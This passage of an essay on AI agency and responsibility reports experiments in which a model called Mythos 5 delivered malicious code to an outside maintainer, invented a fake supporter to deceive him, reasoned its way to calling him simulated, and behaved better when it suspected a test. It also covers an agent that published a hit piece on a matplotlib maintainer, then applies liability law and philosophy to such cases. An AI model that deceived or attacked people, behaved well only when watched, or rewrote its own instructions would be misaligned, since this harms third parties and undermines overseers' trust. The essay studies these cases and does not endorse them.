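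The researchers also ran 100 other simulated scenarios to see whether the incident was isolated. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and five other models in 0 to 8 percent. Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's newer models, never did so.

These experiments meet several of Summerfield and colleagues' demands, since they count outcomes, vary one factor at a time and compare models. Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, but the exercise called for hacking, and Bot Mutiny reports that the instructions mistakenly ruled out the route the designers had intended. The researchers relied on another language model, Opus 5, to classify the results. They also relied on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced their actions.

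The better conduct of newer models is also hard to interpret, because they raised the possibility that they were being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, and developers keep it because it passed, its good conduct could be deceptive in the functional sense even if the model intends nothing.

### Acting one way and answering another

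Mythos 5's answers don't show that it lacked the intention to attack. A smoker who tells a doctor that smoking is harmful and then lights a cigarette still means to smoke. Mythos 5 is unusual in how little its answers had to do with its actions.

One explanation is that the question itself made the difference, because asking whether an attack would harm a real person directs the model's attention to harm, which might not otherwise come up. Of the runs in which models attacked, 11 to 57 percent included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm, depending on the model.

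Anthropic's replays, summarised in Bot Mutiny, partly support this explanation. The company restarted the model at different points, with and without edits pointing out that real people were involved.

| Where the replay started | Attacked without the edits | Attacked with the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Early, before the attack began | 83% | 13% |
| In the middle of the attack or later | 98% | 95% |

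The early edits inserted a thought about possible harm into the model's earlier reasoning and had a large effect. The later edits changed the transcript to show that the model was dealing with real developers and had almost no effect. Anthropic suggests that the model had built up a kind of "momentum". AISI's replays began when the model was about to submit the code, which may be why AISI's 16 additions had so little effect.

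Momentum could be a sign of intention or of its absence. The American philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions differ from mere desires because they commit people to a plan that they don't reconsider without good reason. A model that holds to its plan behaves somewhat like this. A sceptic can answer that after a long record of an attack, the most likely continuation is more of the same. But Mythos 5 adapted when its first approach met resistance, creating another fake person to support the change. Such persistence is good evidence of a goal in the thin sense.

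Järviniemi and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the model reached whatever conclusion let it continue its task. They identified 15 kinds of bad argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary errors should sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion. Some answers treated dates in 2026 as proof of a simulation, although it was 2026. Others included the argument that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a real stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be real. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones.

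The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, and so favoured reasoning that let them finish. They had no access to the details of training, so they could not test this. If they are right, the bad arguments have a function, like the gallery chatbot's false hours, but they mislead the model itself first.

Whether Mythos 5 believed that the maintainer was real depends on the definition of belief. On Ren and colleagues' definition, its belief would be the answer it consistently gave to a neutral question, and with enough additions to the summary it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. On Ward and colleagues' definition, a belief has to affect what a system does. Mythos 5 attacked whether or not the summary described the maintainer as real, so judging by its conduct, it seems to have had no belief on the matter. Its answers also shifted when Järviniemi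 and colleagues repeated the question after every step. It answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this.

The explicit prohibition changed Mythos 5's behavior in 22 of 25 samples. So the model could still respond to the content of its summary, but it responded much more to a prohibition on attacking than to a statement that somebody would be hurt.

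Other people's intentions can't explain the fake identities. Nobody at AISI or Anthropic was using the model to tell the maintainer that an independent person supported the code, and the maintainer had not agreed to any make-believe. If anyone asserted that this supporter existed, it was the system. By Ward and colleagues' definition, it was at least attempting deception if it created the false supporter to get the code accepted. Another replay could test this by having the maintainer accept the code before the second account appeared. If the model then no longer invented a supporter, it would be fairly clear that the supporter's purpose was to get the code accepted.

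The model's treatment of the maintainer can therefore reasonably be called "a severe form of dishonesty." If a person had done the same, the phrase would also imply that they knew the victim was real and went ahead anyway. The experiments don't establish that Mythos 5 knew this, because its answers and its actions suggest different beliefs.

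## Who is responsible for what the system says and does

Whether Mythos 5 knew its victim was real affects how much blame it could deserve. Its knowledge matters much less in deciding who should have paid if the attack had succeeded, because the law often makes people pay for harm they didn't intend or foresee.

### Causing harm, paying for it and deserving blame

Suppose a tree falls on a parked car. The tree caused the damage, but it is an agent only in the very broad sense that rain is. The tree's owner may be liable, meaning the law can require them to pay. The owner is also to blame if a gardener had warned them that the trunk was rotten, but nobody is to blame if a freak storm brought down a healthy tree.

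Only blame requires an agent in the thick sense, one that can understand reasons and answer for what it does. Liability requires somebody a court can order to pay, such as a person or a company. Whatever caused the harm need not be an agent, and whoever pays need not have done anything wrong. In many countries, the maker of a faulty kettle has to compensate anyone it burns, even if the maker was careful.

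According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook answerability, the duty to explain what happened. A company can pay for a chatbot's mistake without explaining how it happened.

### Whether an artifact can be a moral agent

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that something can do good or evil without having mental states, free will or responsibility. Their guidelines for calling something an agent have three parts:

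- Interactivity: it responds to its surroundings by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can also change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether something qualifies as an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to consider. A language model calculating one token follows fixed rules and does nothing until it receives text, but a language agent that runs on a schedule and rewrites its own instructions seems to qualify. Floridi and Sanders call an agent morally good if all its actions respect a certain threshold, and evil if any action violates it.

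On this view, people can condemn a program's conduct and switch the program off without settling whether it has a mind. But "evil" loses much of its usual meaning. A spam filter that learns from experience might cross the threshold by deleting an urgent email from a hospital, but resenting the filter would make no sense.

The opposite view comes from the American philosopher Deborah Johnson. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, sets out five conditions for an action that we can judge morally:

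1. An agent has beliefs, desires and an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly.
3. The inner states cause the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect falls on someone it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks computers meet the last four conditions but can never meet the first. Two men may have the same beliefs about a woman and the same desire to stop her, but only one picks up a gun. His intention distinguishes him, and in Johnson's view it comes from his freedom. Some computers are also unpredictable, but Johnson says we have no way of knowing whether they are unpredictable in the way that matters. That is a reason for doubt, but it seems too weak to support her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents.

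Johnson doesn't regard computers as morally neutral, however. A landmine that kills a child years after a war didn't choose to, but unlike a falling rock, it kills because somebody designed it to explode and somebody else buried it. She therefore asks us to judge the designer, the artifact and the user together.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) replies to Floridi and Sanders with a case close to Block's lookup machine. It concludes that an artificial agent controlled by a table that nothing can modify is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible. An agent that changes its own programming is a harder case. Language agents fall between the two, since they may be able to rewrite their files but not the model's weights.

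*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* argues that robots can't be responsible because, as products of engineering, they lack the necessary autonomy. An artifact's origin seemed a poor reason to deny that it has goals, but it may matter more for blame. If someone brainwashed a man into hating his neighbour, we would hesitate to blame the man for acting on that hatred, even though it would now be his own. Anyone who thinks machines can be responsible would have to explain how training differs from brainwashing, perhaps by showing that the system can examine its values and reject them.

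### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes nobody deserves blame for what a machine does, including its makers and users, because people are responsible only for what they know about and can control. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to its operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

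Machines that learn don't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive, who misses an important meeting, waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, and its makers could not have predicted the delay. They can't remove such errors either, because the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for the delay and unrealistic to give up learning machines, so society faces a "responsibility gap".

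Johnson replies that people who release a machine without knowing what it will do are taking a risk, and can be held responsible for taking it. Her example is a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm and learns better methods. Its designer may not know how it got into a particular computer, but this is no excuse. Other philosophers argue that whoever gives a machine the freedom to act on their behalf accepts responsibility in advance for what it does.

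The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, but separates this from responsibility for a particular delay. Matthias also rejects statistics as an answer, since knowing that 97 percent of lifts work well doesn't prevent an error. But a bottling company that knows one bottle in 100,000 will burst can be responsible for an injury without knowing which bottle will burst. Likewise, a language model's developers can't predict each false answer, but they know some will occur.

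A gap in blame remains if everyone took reasonable care and the harm was of a kind nobody could have expected. Matthias's example is a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, through no fault of its operator. Society shares the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. It could do the same for learning machines, so that victims are compensated even when nobody is to blame.

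The gap doesn't make the machine blameworthy either, even if everyone else is innocent. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could properly punish an autonomous weapon, because it can't suffer.

### One wrong answer, read four ways

Suppose Nadia photographs a wild mushroom and asks her chatbot whether it is safe to eat. The chatbot says it is, and she eats it and becomes seriously ill. Who is responsible depends partly on what we take the chatbot to be.

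| If the chatbot is | The wrong answer is | Who probably pays | Who might deserve blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| A publication | False information | Often nobody but Nadia, unless the publisher owed her a duty of care | A careless author or editor, if there is one |
| A product | The result of a defect, if the design or warnings were inadequate | The company, even if it was careful | Designers who knew of the danger and ignored it |
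| Part of Nadia's mind | A mistake of her own | Nadia | Nadia, if she was careless |
| An agent | Bad advice from somebody else | The company, if the chatbot acts for it as an employee would | The company's managers, and the chatbot too if it is an agent in the thick sense |

The first row has a precedent in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a case brought by two people who became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A US appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot that identifies mushrooms contains information, like the book, and is also a tool, like the charts.

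The third row assigns too much responsibility to Nadia. A resource belongs to her mind only if she accepts its answers automatically, so the more firmly the chatbot belonged to her mind, the less likely she would be to catch its mistakes. More of those mistakes would then count as hers, even if the company had caused them.

The extended-mind view doesn't require this result. A newly generated answer fails Clark and Chalmers's fourth condition, though a note Nadia had saved about safe mushrooms might pass. If an update garbled that note, it would still be odd to excuse the company because the damage was inside her mind. A pacemaker is similarly part of a patient's body, but it is also a product, and its manufacturer is answerable if it fails.

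If a human employee of the company had given Nadia the advice at work, the company would usually have to pay. Treating the chatbot as an agent, as in the fourth row, would therefore not release the company from liability unless the law also treated the chatbot as an independent business with its own money.

### An airline and its chatbot

Air Canada tried something like that defence. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt looked for flights on the airline's website. A chatbot there suggested that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking. DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* reports that the chatbot also linked to a page of the website that contradicted this. The airline refused a refund, and Moffatt claimed $880.

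In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable to Moffatt for negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, this required that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently made a false or misleading statement through the chatbot, and that Moffatt relied on the statement and lost money as a result. None of these requirements depends on whether the chatbot had beliefs, goals or intentions.

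Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the argument a "remarkable submission". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for lawyers, Hedley (2024) cautions that the decision was low-level and its analysis rather superficial. In a reply, Low (2024) quotes the tribunal's view that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website".

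That is close to treating the chatbot as a publication, yet Air Canada had to pay and the publisher of the mushroom encyclopedia did not, because Air Canada was informing a customer about its own fares. The tribunal also did not make Moffatt responsible for catching the chatbot's mistake, since it saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't.

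### Speech or product

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whether to treat a chatbot as a publication or a product. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after long involvement with chatbots on the app Character.AI. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google, which she said had supplied technology for the app.

According to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the company argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, barred the lawsuit as it had barred similar claims about older media. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She noted that a chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights, but accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, a defence that didn't require the chatbot to be a speaker.

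The defence still depended on the chatbot's output being speech, and Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that it was. She drew on an opinion in which Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticises the ruling, and FIRE calls the court's analysis cursory. The dispute resembles the one over meaning, because people can learn from words that nobody intended.

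Conway also decided that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in the conversations. Garcia's complaints about the design included the app's failure to check users' ages and the characters' human mannerisms.

This division works well for a missing age check but less well for the model itself, because a language model's design consists largely of tendencies to produce some words rather than others. A printer can bind a book badly without changing its words. But if Nadia's chatbot tends to present guesses as certain, that tendency is part of both its design and what it writes.

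In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle Garcia's lawsuit along with those of other families (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). Conway had assumed for her ruling that Garcia's allegations were true, so no court had decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

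### What legislators have chosen

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, rules out one way of exploiting the responsibility gap. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make defendants liable for everything an AI system does, because they can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly at fault. It also doesn't settle whether the system is an agent.

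The European Union has mainly chosen to treat software as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effects of any ability it has to keep learning after it goes on sale. Matthias thought such learning made it unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible, but under the directive the manufacturer may be liable for its effects.

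The directive covers injuries such as Nadia's, but not purely financial losses such as Moffatt's. Its preamble excludes information, including the content of e-books, from the definition of a product. A court would therefore have to decide whether defective software or false information caused Nadia's illness, much as Conway tried to separate design from expression.

Some American states have responded to the view that AI systems are agents by denying them the legal personhood that companies have. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would also declare AI systems nonsentient. Such laws stop companies from shifting their debts to a program that owns nothing, but they can't determine whether a system has goals or feelings.

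### The agent that attacked a programmer

These rules work only if a victim can find someone to sue. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent responded with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and released its personality file. Shambaugh reproduces the statement and the file in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the harness that keeps an agent's personality in SOUL.md. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared.

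Nobody outside can confirm this. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an AI. His evidence for the first possibility includes 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. These percentages are the careful judgement of one person, who was also the target of the attack.

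If the operator ordered the attack, there is no responsibility gap, because the agent was a means of carrying out a human plan. Even if the operator's account is true, they gave the agent a blog and told it to deal with responses without asking. This resembles Johnson's case of people who release a program without knowing what it will do. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the post appeared, when its behaviour was no longer a surprise. These facts support blaming the operator for carelessness, but not for malice.

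It is less clear who wrote the personality file. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God", and a spelling mistake nearby suggests a human author. It also included instructions not to stand down and to champion free speech, but the operator didn't know when those lines had appeared or changed. OpenClaw's standard file invites agents to revise it, so the agent may have written some of them. If so, the agent would have helped form the character that attacked Shambaugh, but only because a person had let it edit the file and stopped checking.

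The file did not tell the agent to attack anyone, and even included a rule against being obnoxious. Shambaugh finds it remarkable that the file was so ordinary, since people usually need elaborate tricks to get a model past its safety training. This shifts some responsibility towards the model's maker, because a company can expect customers to ask for assistants with strong opinions. But the operator had switched between several companies' models, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Without the logs, Shambaugh couldn't tell which company's model had produced the post. OpenClaw's developers are further removed from the post, though they supplied the standard file and gave the agent the means to act on it.

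The AI Incident Database lists both the unknown operator and MJ Rathbun itself among those alleged to have deployed the system. This is a reasonable description of causes if the agent acted without direction, but a much less useful guide to liability, since the agent can't pay damages. The operator could pay but is anonymous, so the immediate obstacle to holding someone responsible was simpler than the one Matthias described. Shambaugh would not have known whom to sue even if a human had been plainly at fault. Another post on The Shamblog calls for operators to be liable for their agents and for a way to trace each agent to its owner.

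Whether the agent itself deserved blame depends partly on what it did after the post. It published an apology, and Shambaugh knows of no further attacks. A person who apologises and then behaves better may have understood what was wrong. But the agent may instead have behaved better because its operator told it to act more professionally after the complaints began. Researchers with the logs and files could test this by restarting the agent without that instruction and rejecting another of its proposals. If it refrained from another attack and gave its treatment of Shambaugh as the reason, that would be some evidence that it could answer for its conduct.

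Punishing the agent that wrote the post would be harder. Somebody could close its account, erase SOUL.md or retrain one of the models it had used, but it is unclear which of these would punish the agent.
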